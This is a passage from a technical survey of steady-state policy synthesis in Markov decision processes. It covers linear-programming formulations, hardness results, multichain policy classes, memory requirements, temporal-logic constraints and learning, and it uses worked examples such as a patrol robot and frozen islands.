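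When the target prescribes only the frequency of each label, the frequencies of single states are unknown, so the equations again contain products of unknowns. Akshay and colleagues solved these quadratic equations with a general method that needs polynomial memory but may take exponential time. Velasquez later showed that using x(s, a) as the unknowns makes this version linear too, so it can be solved in polynomial time. However, the abstract of Velasquez's paper describes steady-state control only as a problem known to be in polynomial space, and some later papers also quote only that result. Velasquez and colleagues correctly credit Akshay's team with a polynomial-time method for exact targets.

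The undecidability proof concerns an agent that can't tell any of its states apart. Akshay and colleagues treat its policy as a fixed sequence of actions, like a word fed to a machine that changes state at random as it reads each letter. One special action ends the word and sends the agent to a "good" state if the machine accepts and a "bad" state otherwise, and the agent stays there forever. A policy can then meet a target of one half for each of these two states if and only if the machine accepts some word with probability 1/2. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so none can decide the control problem either. The MDP in this proof isn't ergodic, and they left the ergodic case with partial observation open.

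Velasquez doesn't assume an ergodic MDP, so the program in that paper needs extra unknowns to ensure that every state can reach every other under the chosen policy. These unknowns describe two flows. The first starts at one chosen state and runs only along transitions the policy uses. Every other state must receive some of this flow and pass on less than it receives, which is possible only if the agent can reach every state from the chosen one. The second flow runs along the reversed transitions and guarantees that the agent can also get back. Requiring every state to reach every other can be too strict. If a robot starts in an entrance hall to which it can never return, the program has no solution, even though the robot may easily meet its bounds.

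In tests with four actions per state and two possible successors per action, a simplex solver took 0.8 seconds for 1,000 states, 86 seconds for 5,000 and 550 seconds for 10,000. An interior-point solver took 1,514 seconds for 10,000 states. The abstract mentions more than 10,000 states, but the published running times stop at 10,000. The flow unknowns make this program much larger than the basic one. With 10,000 states, there are 40,000 unknowns x(s, a) and up to 160,000 more for the two flows.

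### Requiring a deterministic policy

An operator may still want a deterministic stationary policy, which needs no random numbers or memory and which a technician can read as a table of one action per state. This restriction makes the problem much harder. Velasquez proved that it is NP-hard by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network has a closed tour that passes through every junction exactly once.

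The reduction turns each junction in a network of n junctions into a state, and each road into an action that always leads to the next junction. The specification requires a frequency of exactly 1/n in every state. An agent following a deterministic policy eventually repeats a single loop, so it can meet the specification only if that loop visits all n junctions once each. The proof does not use rewards, so even finding a policy that meets the specification is hard, let alone finding the best one.

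The Petersen graph, a network of ten junctions with three roads each, has no tour that visits every junction exactly once and returns to its start. An agent that picks a road at random at every junction spends a tenth of its time at each in the long run, but no deterministic stationary policy achieves this from a fixed starting junction.

Networks of this kind usually give multichain MDPs, but the problem is also hard in unichain ones, and with a single bound. Suppose an inspection robot goes around a fixed circuit that consists of an office, where it spends one step per lap, and n stations. At station i it chooses between a quick check of one step and a thorough check of 1 + wᵢ steps on average, where wᵢ is a given whole number. (A thorough check ends with probability 1/(1 + wᵢ) at each step.) The office's frequency is one divided by the expected length of a lap, or

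1 / (1 + n + the sum of wᵢ over the stations with thorough checks).

If the operator requires this frequency to be exactly 1/(1 + n + W), a deterministic policy must choose stations whose numbers wᵢ add up to W. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A randomized policy can meet the same requirement whenever W is at most the sum of all the wᵢ, and by Ross's limit it needs to randomize at only one station.

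Velasquez, Alkhouri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Deterministic Controller Synthesis from Steady-State Distributions*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if there are only two actions and every action has only one possible outcome. They proposed two integer linear programs (linear programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers), one for unichain and one for multichain MDPs. Solvers can handle many such programs in practice, but no known method solves all of them in polynomial time.

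Velasquez and colleagues, who combine steady-state bounds with temporal logic, force the policy to be deterministic with a short addition to the linear program. For each state-action pair they add an unknown π(a | s) that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

x(s, a) ≤ π(a | s), and Σ π(a | s) = 1 over the actions in s.

Exactly one action in each state then has π(a | s) = 1. All other actions must have frequency 0, so the selected action's frequency equals x(s).

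For the patrol robot with a dock floor of 0.2, these constraints allow three of the four deterministic policies, and the best is return/leave. A solver typically begins by letting π(a | s) take fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the reward. Here that limit is 0.8, no tighter than without the new constraints, so the solver has to split the problem into cases. If the robot always rests, the reward is 0. If it always leaves, continuing violates the floor and returning earns 0.5. This is quick with two states, but the number of cases can double with each additional state that offers two actions.

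Running times reflect the difficulty. With the same solver and model of processor as in the tests with 10,000 states, Velasquez and colleagues took on average between 1.4 seconds and 5.6 minutes to solve random grids of only 256 cells, depending on the temporal requirement. The temporal requirements account for part of this time because they enlarge the model.

Approximation may avoid this hardness. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies in time polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the permitted error. The algorithm requires costs that can be computed recursively over both time and states, as ordinary expected totals can. A long-run frequency has no final step from which to start such a recursion, so the algorithm doesn't directly apply to steady-state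 bounds.

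## When an agent can settle in different parts of its environment

The linear program for the patrol robot works because each of the robot's policies has a single recurrent class. In a multichain MDP, the policy computed from the program's frequencies may not produce those frequencies.

Atia and colleagues illustrate the failure with three states. The agent can never return to s₁ once it has left, so only s₂ and s₃ matter in the long run. In each of these it can stay or move to the other. Suppose it starts in s₂. The flow equations then allow the solution

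x(s₂, stay) = x(s₃, stay) = 0.5,

with every other unknown equal to 0. Both states balance, because the agent enters and leaves each of them only by staying there. Dividing x(s, a) by x(s) gives the policy that always stays put. An agent that follows it never leaves s₂, so the true frequencies are 1 and 0. If the operator had asked for at least 25% of the time in s₃, the solution would meet the floor and the policy would miss it completely.

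The patrol robot has the same problem once it can hold its position in P. If it must spend at least 0.2 of its time at the dock, the best reward is still 0.8, and one optimal corner solution is x(P, hold) = 0.8 and x(D, rest) = 0.2. The resulting policy is to hold in P and rest in D, so a robot that starts in P never docks. As in the building with two wings, the balance equations do not determine how the agent divides its time between recurrent classes.

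### A second set of unknowns

Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, recounts how Denardo and Fox extended the program in 1968 to cover several recurrent classes. Next to the frequencies x(s, a), the extended program has unknowns y(s, a) ≥ 0 for the initial phase. Roughly, y(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before it settles. If β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, the constraints for every state s′ are:

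- Flow balance: Σ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a), as before.
- Initial phase: Σ x(s′, a) + Σ y(s′, a) = β(s′) + Σ y(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a).

The right-hand side of the initial-phase equation counts arrivals in s′, whether the agent starts there or moves there. On the left-hand side, x represents the agent settling in s′ and y represents it carrying on. Summing this equation over all states cancels the y terms and leaves Σ x(s, a) = 1, so the program needs no separate constraint on the sum of x.

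The policy takes action a with probability x(s, a)/x(s) in states where x(s) is positive, and with probability y(s, a)/y(s) in states where only y(s) is positive. In any other state, it can take any action.

This still doesn't fix the three-state example. The solution with frequencies of 0.5 and 0.5 remains feasible, now with y(s₂, move) = 0.5, which means the agent moves to s₃ with probability one half before it settles. But because x(s₂) is positive, the rule computes the policy in s₂ from x alone, without using y(s₂, move).

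Different solutions can lead to the same policy because the rule discards information. In an example from Kallenberg, states 1, 2 and 3 form a loop, the agent can go from state 2 to either 3 or 4, and it can never leave state 4. It starts in each state with probability 1/4.

| Solution | Frequency of each loop state | Frequency of state 4 | y(2, go to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

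In both solutions, x(2) is positive and the agent's only settled action in state 2 is to go on to 3. Both therefore give the policy that follows the loop forever, under which state 4 has a frequency of 1/4. A floor of 0.4 on state 4 would rule out solution A but accept solution B, even though the resulting policy violates the floor.

Without a specification, the lost information does no harm. If an optimal solution has the agent sometimes settle in a state and sometimes move on, both choices must give the same long-run average reward, since otherwise a different split would give more. Hordijk and Kallenberg proved in 1979 that, in this case, every optimal corner solution yields an optimal deterministic policy. With a specification, the split itself can be valuable, but a stationary policy can't settle in a state on some visits and leave it for good on others.

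Kallenberg concludes that stationary policies are not sufficient for constrained multichain problems, but that policies that depend on both the current state and the time are. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Kallenberg, 1984) gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy of this kind. Atia and colleagues object that the algorithm requires a lot of computation and can prescribe a different rule at every time step.

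### Frequencies that jump

Long-run frequencies in a multichain MDP can also change abruptly when the policy barely changes. Akshay and colleagues describe an agent that starts in a state q₀, where it can stay or move to q₁, which it can never leave. If it moves with probability 1/(n + 1) at each step, it takes n + 1 steps on average but is certain to move eventually, so the long-run frequency of q₁ is 1 for every n. As n grows, these policies approach the policy of always staying in q₀, which gives q₁ a frequency of 0.

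Such a jump can't happen in an ergodic MDP. Akshay and colleagues show that the frequencies in an ergodic MDP are ratios of polynomials whose denominators are never zero, so the frequencies vary continuously with the policy.

Lee and Ryu (2026) show in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that the long-run average reward can jump only where the probability of some action reaches zero. As long as a policy gives every action a positive probability, the recurrent classes don't depend on the probabilities, and the average reward varies continuously with them.

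An error therefore matters most when it turns a zero into a positive number or the reverse. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave q₀ with probability 0.0001. If the software rounds probabilities to three decimal places, the agent never leaves, and the frequency of q₁ falls from 1 to 0. An agent that occasionally tries a random action while learning is certain to end up in q₁, even if the policy it is testing always stays in q₀. A model that leaves out a rare transition, such as the one-in-a-million passage between the two wings, contains the same kind of error.

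### Restricting the search

Atia and colleagues keep the stationary policies and the simple rule for deriving them, but search only among policies for which the rule works. Their restrictions concern terminal components, which are sets of states that no action leads out of and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An end component differs in that the agent may be able to leave it by choosing another action. For the patrol robot with "hold", {P, D} is the only terminal component.

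In all three policy classes, every state outside the terminal components must be transient or never visited. The programs enforce this by setting x(s, a) = 0 for those states. The classes differ in what the policy must do inside each terminal component.

| Policy class | Requirement in each terminal component | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving | take every available action with positive probability | x(s, a) > 0 for every action |
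| Class-preserving | keep visiting every state | two flows that connect all the states |
| Class-preserving up to unichain | have exactly one recurrent class | added one at a time, where a solution falls apart |

Every edge-preserving policy is class-preserving, and every class-preserving policy is class-preserving up to unichain. The flows are the same as in Velasquez's program for policies under which every state can reach every other, except that they have to connect only the states within each terminal component.

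With these restrictions, x matches the true frequencies. Inside a terminal component, the policy has one recurrent class, so the balance equations fix the proportions. Outside the terminal components, x is zero, so the policy follows y and discards nothing. Adding up the initial-phase equations over a component's recurrent class then shows that the component's total frequency equals the probability that the agent ends up in it.

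Atia and colleagues prove that the edge-preserving program has a solution exactly when some edge-preserving policy meets the specification, and that an optimal solution yields the best such policy. They prove the same for class-preserving policies. *Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), an earlier paper by Atia, Beckus and colleagues, covered only the edge-preserving case.

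A linear program can't handle a strict inequality such as x(s, a) > 0, so in practice the constraint becomes x(s, a) ≥ ε for a small ε. As ε shrinks, the best reward approaches the upper limit for the class. Atia and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁴.

For the patrol robot with "hold", this constraint rules out the hold/rest policy without lowering the reward of 0.8. However, one optimal corner solution takes "continue" and "return" in only 0.01% of steps each and "leave" in 0.011%, and otherwise holds or rests. The robot then patrols for about 7,300 steps at a time and docks for about 1,800. Its dock frequency is exactly 0.2, but this depends on the robot moving from P to D with probability 0.00014 per step. If the true probability were lower by 0.0001, the dock frequency would fall to 0.06. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still be extremely sensitive to errors in the transition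 probabilities. An operator can avoid this by choosing a larger ε or capping the use of "hold".

### The iterative algorithm

No single program always works for the largest class of policies, those that are class-preserving up to unichain. The algorithm first solves the program without positivity or flow constraints, then builds a graph of the states and actions that the solution uses. If the part of the graph in each terminal component is strongly connected, meaning that every state in it can reach every other, the policy meets the specification and is the best in its class. Otherwise, the algorithm finds a set C of states from which the solution never moves to the rest of the component. It adds the constraint that the actions leading out of C must have a positive total frequency and solves the program again.

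For the robot with "hold", the initial solution might be x(P, hold) = 0.8 and x(D, rest) = 0.2. Nothing connects P and D in this solution, so the algorithm requires the robot to sometimes use the actions that lead from P to D. By flow balance, the robot must then also leave D, so the graph is connected.

The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, because there are only finitely many sets C. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the size of the component, but Atia and colleagues report that a few rounds were enough in their experiments. The final policy may be suboptimal, because each added constraint can exclude the best policy.

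They argue that the algorithm always finds a policy because, in the worst case, it forces every action into use and arrives at an edge-preserving policy. This assumes that some edge-preserving policy meets the specification. Suppose three rooms A, M and B lie in a row, and the agent can stay in A or B or walk between them through M. It starts in A and earns reward only in B. The specification caps the frequency of M at 0 and that of B at 0.5. The initial solution divides the time equally between A and B. The algorithm then requires a positive frequency for leaving A, which contradicts the cap on M, so the program has no solution. Yet an agent that stays in A meets the specification, and its policy belongs to the class.

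### Bounding what happens before the agent settles

The unknowns y(s, a) also allow Atia and colleagues to bound the expected number of visits to states that the agent only passes through. If L is a set of states outside the terminal components, they add

l ≤ Σ y(s, a) ≤ u, summed over the states s in L and their actions.

For every solution whose policy is class-preserving up to unichain, y(s) provably equals the expected number of visits to s. The bounds l and u are now counts, so they can exceed 1.

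Such a cap is useful even if the operator has no interest in those states. The reward in the program depends only on x, so an agent that takes a million steps to settle scores as well as one that takes ten. In simulations averaged over 5,000 runs, Atia and colleagues found that agents without a cap lingered in the transient part of the environment. With a cap of 5 or 500 expected steps there, the observed averages approached their long-run values much sooner.

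### The frozen islands

Atia and colleagues tested the methods on their example of an agent on frozen islands, using an 8 × 8 grid with one large island of 32 cells and two small islands of 16 cells each. The agent starts in a random cell of the large island. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. Each small island has four cells with logs, one with a canoe and one for fishing. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step for fishing. On each small island, it must spend at least 25% of its total time at the logs, 5% at the canoe and 10% fishing. The minimums for logs and canoes on the two islands add up to 60% of the time, so the average reward per step can't exceed 0.4.

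The table gives the frequencies each policy actually attains and compares the reward in the program's solution with the reward the policy earns.

| Method | Logs, islands 1 and 2 | Canoe, islands 1 and 2 | Fishing, islands 1 and 2 | Computed reward | Attained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.10 | – | – |
| Class-preserving up to unichain | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.3621 | 0.3621 |
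| Class-preserving | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.3605 | 0.3605 |
| Edge-preserving | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.3547 | 0.3547 |
| Extended program without restrictions | 0.17, 0.36 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.14 | 0.3621 | 0.3278 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 0.04, 0 | 0.0037, 0.0013 | 0.52, 0.39 | 0.3576 | 0.9061 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.21 | 0.3617 | 0.5530 |

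The three restricted methods meet every floor. The extended program misses the floors for logs and the canoe on island 1. Under its policy, the agent's shares of time on island 1 are all about 0.7 times their computed values, and those on island 2 are all about 1.4 times. So the agent divides its time in the right proportions within each island, but it goes to island 2 too often because the policy has lost part of the information about the initial phase.

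The restricted methods earn similar rewards, with the edge-preserving policy earning 0.0074 less than the best one. The minimum frequency ε could explain much of the difference. The small islands have 32 cells with four moves each, so requiring a frequency of at least ε = 10⁻⁴ for each of the 128 cell-move pairs commits about 1.3% of all steps.

In a second test, an agent collects tolls in one of three cities. Each city has up to 25 counties, with roads running both ways between every pair, but only a few roads earn tolls. Atia and colleagues report that the edge-preserving loss grows with the square of the number of counties because the agent must use every road. But with 25 counties per city there are 1,800 one-way roads, so the same minimum ε per road takes up 18% of all steps. A smaller ε would reduce the loss, since an edge-preserving policy can use the roads without tolls as rarely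 as the operator likes.

The agent also had to visit three sets of cells on the large island before it left, on average at least 10 times for tools, 12 for gas and 15 for supplies, with at most 200 steps there in total. The restricted methods exceeded all three minimums. The extended program's solution also met them, with 19.3, 15.5 and 21.2 visits, but its policy made only 5.6, 4.0 and 5.8.

With discounting, the agent fishes far more than the program's solution indicates and violates four floors. At γ = 0.999 it hardly visits the logs, and at γ = 0.9999 the violations are smaller. Atia and colleagues' figures suggest that the discounted reward converges to the long-run reward as γ approaches 1, although they remark that it does not. Between γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999, the attained reward falls from 0.9061 to 0.5530 and the computed reward rises from 0.3576 to 0.3617, both towards the long-run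 reward of 0.3621, but two values of γ are too few to establish convergence.

Convergence can fail for the robot with "hold". Suppose it starts at the dock and its discounted dock share must be at least 0.2. One optimal policy leaves the dock with probability 4(1 − γ)/γ per step, which is about 0.004 at γ = 0.999, and then holds its position on patrol forever. The discounted dock share is exactly 0.2 and the discounted reward is 0.8, but the long-run dock frequency is 0 and the long-run reward is 1, however close γ is to 1. As γ rises, the robot leaves the dock later, as in the example from Akshay and colleagues.

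Atia and colleagues also timed the programs on larger versions of the islands, with 20 random instances of each size on a desktop computer.

| Program | 64 × 64 cells | 128 × 128 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving | 0.12 s | 20 s |
| Class-preserving | 20 s | 934 s |
| One round of the iterative algorithm | 0.16 s | 5.4 s |

The flow constraints make the class-preserving program by far the slowest, and its rewards are close to those of the other methods. The edge-preserving program with a carefully chosen ε therefore looks like the better default.

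### Policies that the restriction excludes

Křetínský calls the restriction to edge-preserving policies "very restrictive", because it prevents the agent from settling anywhere outside a terminal component. The two larger classes share this limit. Suppose a robot can patrol a floor safely forever, but one of its actions leads into an open stairwell it can't escape. The stairwell is then the only terminal component, and the robot eventually falls in under every policy in the three classes. If the specification requires any time on the floor, the programs report that no solution exists. The operator has to delete the dangerous action first, which makes the floor a terminal component.

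Deleting actions doesn't help when the agent must settle in different places in different runs. In Křetínský's example with a one-way door between s and t, the agent meets the specification by tossing a coin once, at the start. A stationary policy can't do this, because it would toss the coin again at every step in s. One bit of memory, recording whether the agent has already taken a step, is enough. Křetínský's program covers such policies because it doesn't restrict memory.

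An older construction also needs only one bit of memory. Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, start from a list of frequencies that some policy can attain. Their agent begins with one stationary policy and uses a lottery at each step to decide whether to switch to another. This lottery preserves the information that the extended program's rule discards. If the target for the robot with "hold" is to hold in P 80% of the time and rest at the dock 20%, a robot that starts on patrol could switch to hold/rest at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise return to the dock and switch there.

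Atia and colleagues object that the method needs a target frequency for every state, that the lottery might go on indefinitely, and that the agent needs a marker outside the MDP to record whether it has switched. The first is not much of an obstacle, because the extended program can supply a full target that meets the specification. The marker can be avoided, since Krass and Vrieze show that a stationary policy always suffices if the operator adds certain states and actions to the MDP. For the robot, these could be second copies of P and D that it enters when it switches.

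The switching policy has a more serious drawback for an operator with one robot, which is that it meets the floor only in expectation. 80% of robots that follow it never dock. The edge-preserving policy earns the same reward of 0.8, but its dock frequency is 0.2 in almost every run because the robot keeps moving between P and D. Even the restricted methods can't achieve this on the frozen islands, where no single run can meet all the floors.

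## Policies with memory and requirements on the order of events

The restricted programs of Atia and colleagues can have no solution even when an agent with one bit of memory could meet the bounds. If Křetínský's linear program has no solution, however, then no policy meets the specification, regardless of how much memory the agent has. His program applies to every finite MDP.

### Travelling, switching and settling

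The program divides a run into two phases. The agent first travels, and at some point it switches for good to its long-run behaviour, which keeps it inside one maximal end component. There are three kinds of unknown, none of them negative:

- y(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the switch
- z(s), the probability that the agent switches in s
- x(s, a), the long-run frequency of taking a in s

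If β(s) is the probability of starting in s, the constraints are:

- Transient flow: β(s) + Σ y(s′, a) · T(s | s′, a) = Σ y(s, a) + z(s), for every state s. The agent starts in s or moves there, and then either moves on or switches.
- Certain switch: the z(s) add up to 1 over the states in maximal end components.
- Matching: in every maximal end component, the z(s) and the x(s, a) have the same total.
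- Recurrent flow: the x(s, a) satisfy the same flow balance as in the earlier programs.

The steady-state bounds again limit sums of x(s, a).

These equations add little to earlier work. Křetínský remarks that z(s) could be replaced with the x(s, a), which leads back to the extended program of Denardo and Fox. The important difference is in the policy. Each time the travelling agent arrives in s, it switches to a second policy with probability z(s)/(z(s) + y(s)), where y(s) is the sum of y(s, a) over the actions in s. Otherwise it picks an action in proportion to y(s, a). The second policy produces the frequencies x(s, a) inside the component. One bit of memory records whether the agent has switched, so it can behave differently in the same state before and after.

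In Kallenberg's example with a loop of states 1, 2 and 3 and an exit from 2 to 4, the stationary policy never took the exit, so state 4 had a frequency of 1/4 instead of the required 0.4. The new program allows z(1) = z(3) = 1/4, z(4) = 1/2 and y(2, go to 4) = 1/4. An agent that starts in state 2 takes the exit, and one that starts in 1 or 3 switches at once and goes round the loop forever. This gives state 4 a frequency of 1/2. The program also works for the robot that can patrol a floor safely but has one action that leads into a stairwell. The floor without that action is an end component, so the robot can switch there at the first step and never take the dangerous action.

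The program covers all policies, including those with unlimited memory, because almost every run eventually stays inside one maximal end component, where its visit frequencies satisfy the recurrent flow constraints. If the frequencies never converge, they still converge along a subsequence of times, and the limits lie within the range the specification permits.

Allowing policies to use memory adds almost no computation. The number of unknowns grows linearly with the number of states and actions, and steady-state bounds add inequalities but no unknowns, so a solver runs in polynomial time.

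### How much the agent has to remember

Citing Akshay and colleagues, Velasquez stated in 2019 that stationary policies suffice for steady-state specifications. Křetínský points out that this holds only when every state can reach every other under the policy. An agent that has to settle in different components in different runs needs the one bit of memory described above, as in the example where it tosses a coin before a one-way door.

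Inside a single end component, the agent needs no memory if the operator accepts a small error. For the three states in a row with target frequencies of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, suppose the agent leaves either end with probability ε per step and goes left or right from the middle with equal probability. The middle state then has a frequency of ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the three frequencies are about 0.495, 0.010 and 0.495, and the agent stays at each end for an average of 100 steps at a time. Jonáš and colleagues add that, in a strongly connected MDP, policies that take every available action with positive probability can get arbitrarily close to any attainable frequencies. This favours the edge-preserving programs, provided the minimum frequency they impose on each action is small enough.

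The agent can achieve the exact target (0.5, 0, 0.5) only with unlimited memory. Suppose its memory has m possible contents and the MDP has |S| states, so together they form a Markov chain with N = m · |S| states. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in this chain. If the agent keeps crossing the middle, then from any point it reaches the middle within N steps with probability at least pᴺ, so the middle's frequency is at least pᴺ/N, which is greater than zero. To bring the frequency down to zero, the agent has to keep lowering ε, which requires a record that grows without limit.

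Such a record can be as simple as a step counter. In Křetínský's example, the agent's long-run share of time in s must be 1, but it must also visit t infinitely often. It can do both by moving to t with probability 1/n at step n. The expected number of visits, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the visits never stop, but it grows so slowly that their share of all steps approaches zero. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the agent would average fewer than two visits in total, and in almost every run the visits would stop.

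The agent can easily store the counter, since 64 bits are enough to count every step in any robot's lifetime. The problem is that its visits to t become increasingly rare. The probability that it makes no visit between step n and a later step m is n/m. If t is a maintenance check, a robot that has worked for a year has an even chance of going another year without one, and the expected wait for the next check is infinite.

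### Tolerances

δ-satisfaction, which widens every interval by δ at both ends, avoids both the unlimited memory and the endless waits. If the agent moves from s to t with probability 1/99 at each step, it spends exactly 1% of its time in t. This meets the specification with δ = 0.01, and the agent visits t every 100 steps on average, however long it has been running.

Křetínský proves that this always works. For any δ above 0, every solution of the program yields a policy that needs only the one bit for the switch and satisfies the specification to within δ. Inside each component, the agent follows a stationary policy whose action frequencies are within ε of the computed ones. Without a temporal requirement, it's enough to choose

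ε = δ / (number of actions · max(1, largest reward)).

For the patrol robot with "hold", which has five actions and a largest reward of 1, δ = 0.01 requires ε = 0.002. The errors of the five actions then add up to at most 0.01.

An operator who can't accept a dock frequency of 0.19 can ask for 0.21 and allow an error of 0.01. This fails if no policy meets the stricter bound, and it is never possible for a lower bound of 1 or an upper bound of 0, because neither can be made stricter.

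*MULTIGAIN 2.0* instead lets the user set the largest acceptable average number of steps between visits to the states that matter, and the tool computes the smallest δ that makes this possible. For the states s and t, a limit of 1,000 steps gives δ = 0.001. The tool can't maximize a reward in the same query because it is already minimizing δ.

### From a temporal formula to a larger MDP

Requirements on the order of events are a further reason for an agent to remember. In linear temporal logic, a formula describes a whole run. Besides F ("eventually") and G ("always"), which PRISM's queries also use, it can contain two further operators:

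- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: p holds at every step until q does, and q does eventually hold.

Users can nest all four, so that G F p means "p holds infinitely often" and F G p means "from some point on, p always holds". Suppose the patrol robot's battery suffers from very short charges, and each stay at the dock must last at least two steps. As a formula, this is

G((patrol ∧ X dock) → X X dock).

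Checking the rule as the robot moves requires knowing whether the robot has just arrived at the dock. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can track this. Its four states are "on patrol", "first step at the dock", "later step at the dock" and "rule broken", which it never leaves once entered.

Each state of the product MDP pairs a robot state with an automaton state. The dock D becomes D₁ (first step) and D₂ (later steps), and P and D have further copies for runs that have broken the rule. A stationary policy in the product can choose different actions in D₁ and D₂, so the automaton supplies exactly the memory the rule requires.

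The steady-state bound still concerns the original dock, so it applies to the sum over all copies of D. If the robot starts on patrol and must obey the rule with probability 1, one optimal solution is

x(P, continue) = 0.8, x(D₁, rest) = 0.08, x(D₂, rest) = 0.04, x(D₂, leave) = 0.08.

The dock frequency is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. The robot always rests on its first step at the dock and leaves with probability 2/3 at each later step, so its average stay is again 2.5 steps. The rule therefore does not reduce the best reward, provided the robot has memory. The table gives the best reward for each kind of policy.

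| The robot's choice depends on | Deterministic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| its own state only | 0 | 0 |
| its own state and the automaton's | 1/3 | 0.8 |

If the choice depends only on the robot's own state, then with any positive probability of leaving the dock, the robot will eventually leave after one step, so it has to rest forever. A deterministic policy in the product can make every stay last exactly two steps. But if the robot then always continues on patrol, it docks only 1/6 of the time, which is too little, so it has to return after every step of patrol and earns 1/3.

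### The general method

The two-step rule is easy because a single mistake violates it permanently. Other formulas, such as G F dock, depend on the entire infinite run. For these, Křetínský uses Büchi automata, which accept a run if they pass through accepting states infinitely often. These automata can express all ω-regular requirements, which include every LTL formula and some other requirements, such as rules about even-numbered steps.

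A deterministic Büchi automaton can't recognize F G patrol, because the run so far doesn't determine whether the current patrol will last forever. Křetínský's method allows the automaton one guess, after which it must be deterministic. In the product, the guess becomes an extra choice for the agent, which can make it when it starts patrolling forever. A wrong guess doesn't affect correctness, because the automaton then rejects the run.

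A maximal end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The agent can satisfy the formula by settling in such a component and visiting all its states again and again. The total of x(s, a) in a component equals the probability of settling there, so a formula that must hold with probability at least θ adds just one inequality:

Σ x(s, a) ≤ 1 − θ, summed over all state-action pairs outside the accepting components.

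If θ is below 1, the steady-state bounds average over all runs, including those that violate the formula. For example, if a specification requires G F gather with probability 0.8 and a dock frequency of at least 0.2, a policy could satisfy it by sending 80% of robots to gather forever and leaving the other 20% at the dock. An operator who wants each robot to meet both requirements can set θ to 1 and impose the minimum dock frequency separately in each maximal end component, as Chatterjee and colleagues do for almost-sure bounds.

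The solving time is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. But according to Křetínský, the automata for commonly used formulas are very small.

*MULTIGAIN 2.0* implements the program but uses deterministic Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance rule and are often larger. The tests used grids in which each cell had one of four labels, chosen at random. The formula had to hold with probability at least 0.5, and the frequency of one label had to lie between 0.01 and 0.5. The table gives the range of average solving times over four formulas.

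| Query | 16 × 16 cells | 64 × 64 cells | 128 × 128 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reward | 0.07–0.23 s | 0.6–2.4 s | 2.5–26 s |
| maximize a reward | 0.08–0.30 s | 5–81 s | 107–883 s |

The slowest queries with a reward required the agent to visit each of three of the labels at least once, in any order. The automaton has to record which of the three the agent has already visited. There are eight possible combinations, so the product can be up to eight times as large as the grid.

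### Deterministic policies on the original states

Velasquez and colleagues combine the same kinds of requirement but look for a deterministic policy on the original MDP, not on the product. The agent must therefore take the same action in every copy of a state, so that the frequencies of the copies add up to the frequency of the original state. If the actions differed, the product's frequencies would not correspond to any Markov chain that a deterministic policy produces on the original states.

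Even then, a solution to the product's balance equations may describe behavior the agent can't produce. Suppose the patrol robot follows return/leave, starts on patrol at step 0 and must dock at even-numbered steps infinitely often. It always docks at odd-numbered steps, so it breaks the rule. But the product contains a second loop, in which the robot patrols at odd-numbered steps and docks at even-numbered ones. This loop also satisfies the balance equations, although the robot can never enter it. The dock frequency is 1/2 in both loops, so comparing frequencies with the original chain doesn't expose the error. A correct program must also check that the agent can reach the accepting loop from its starting state. In Křetínský's program, the transient flow ensures this.

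Velasquez and colleagues' integer program took up to 5.6 minutes on average on random grids of 256 cells. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* took at most 0.3 seconds on random grids of the same size, with labels assigned in the same way. The two teams used different computers, but most of the difference probably arises because the integer program requires a deterministic policy. That requirement can also eliminate all the reward, as in the patrol robot example.

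### Learning under temporal constraints

All these methods assume known transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) drops that assumption. The agent maximizes the probability of satisfying one temporal requirement while satisfying another with at least a given probability. In the paper's first example, the agent can take a safe action that reaches a target half the time or a more promising one that leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time. If it must avoid unsafe states with probability at least 0.9, it does best by taking the second action with probability 1/4, which makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state 1/4 · 0.4 = 0.1, the highest allowed.

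The constraint bounds the share of runs in which something happens, not the share of time within a run. For example, a robot that must "always eventually recharge, with probability 0.9" can meet the constraint while recharging less and less often. The method doesn't include a steady-state bound, which would constrain how often the robot recharges in the long run.

The algorithm explores at random, with periodic resets, so that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. It estimates the MDP from the transitions seen so far and solves a linear program for the estimated model. Wagner and colleagues prove that the constraint violation and the loss in the objective both tend to zero with probability 1. They can't bound how long this takes, and no algorithm could have such a bound for all MDPs, because a transition too rare to have appeared in the data can change the probability of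 satisfying a formula from 1 to 0. For example, the probability of satisfying "always eventually dock" drops from 1 to 0 if the agent has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of entering a storeroom from which it can't return to the dock.

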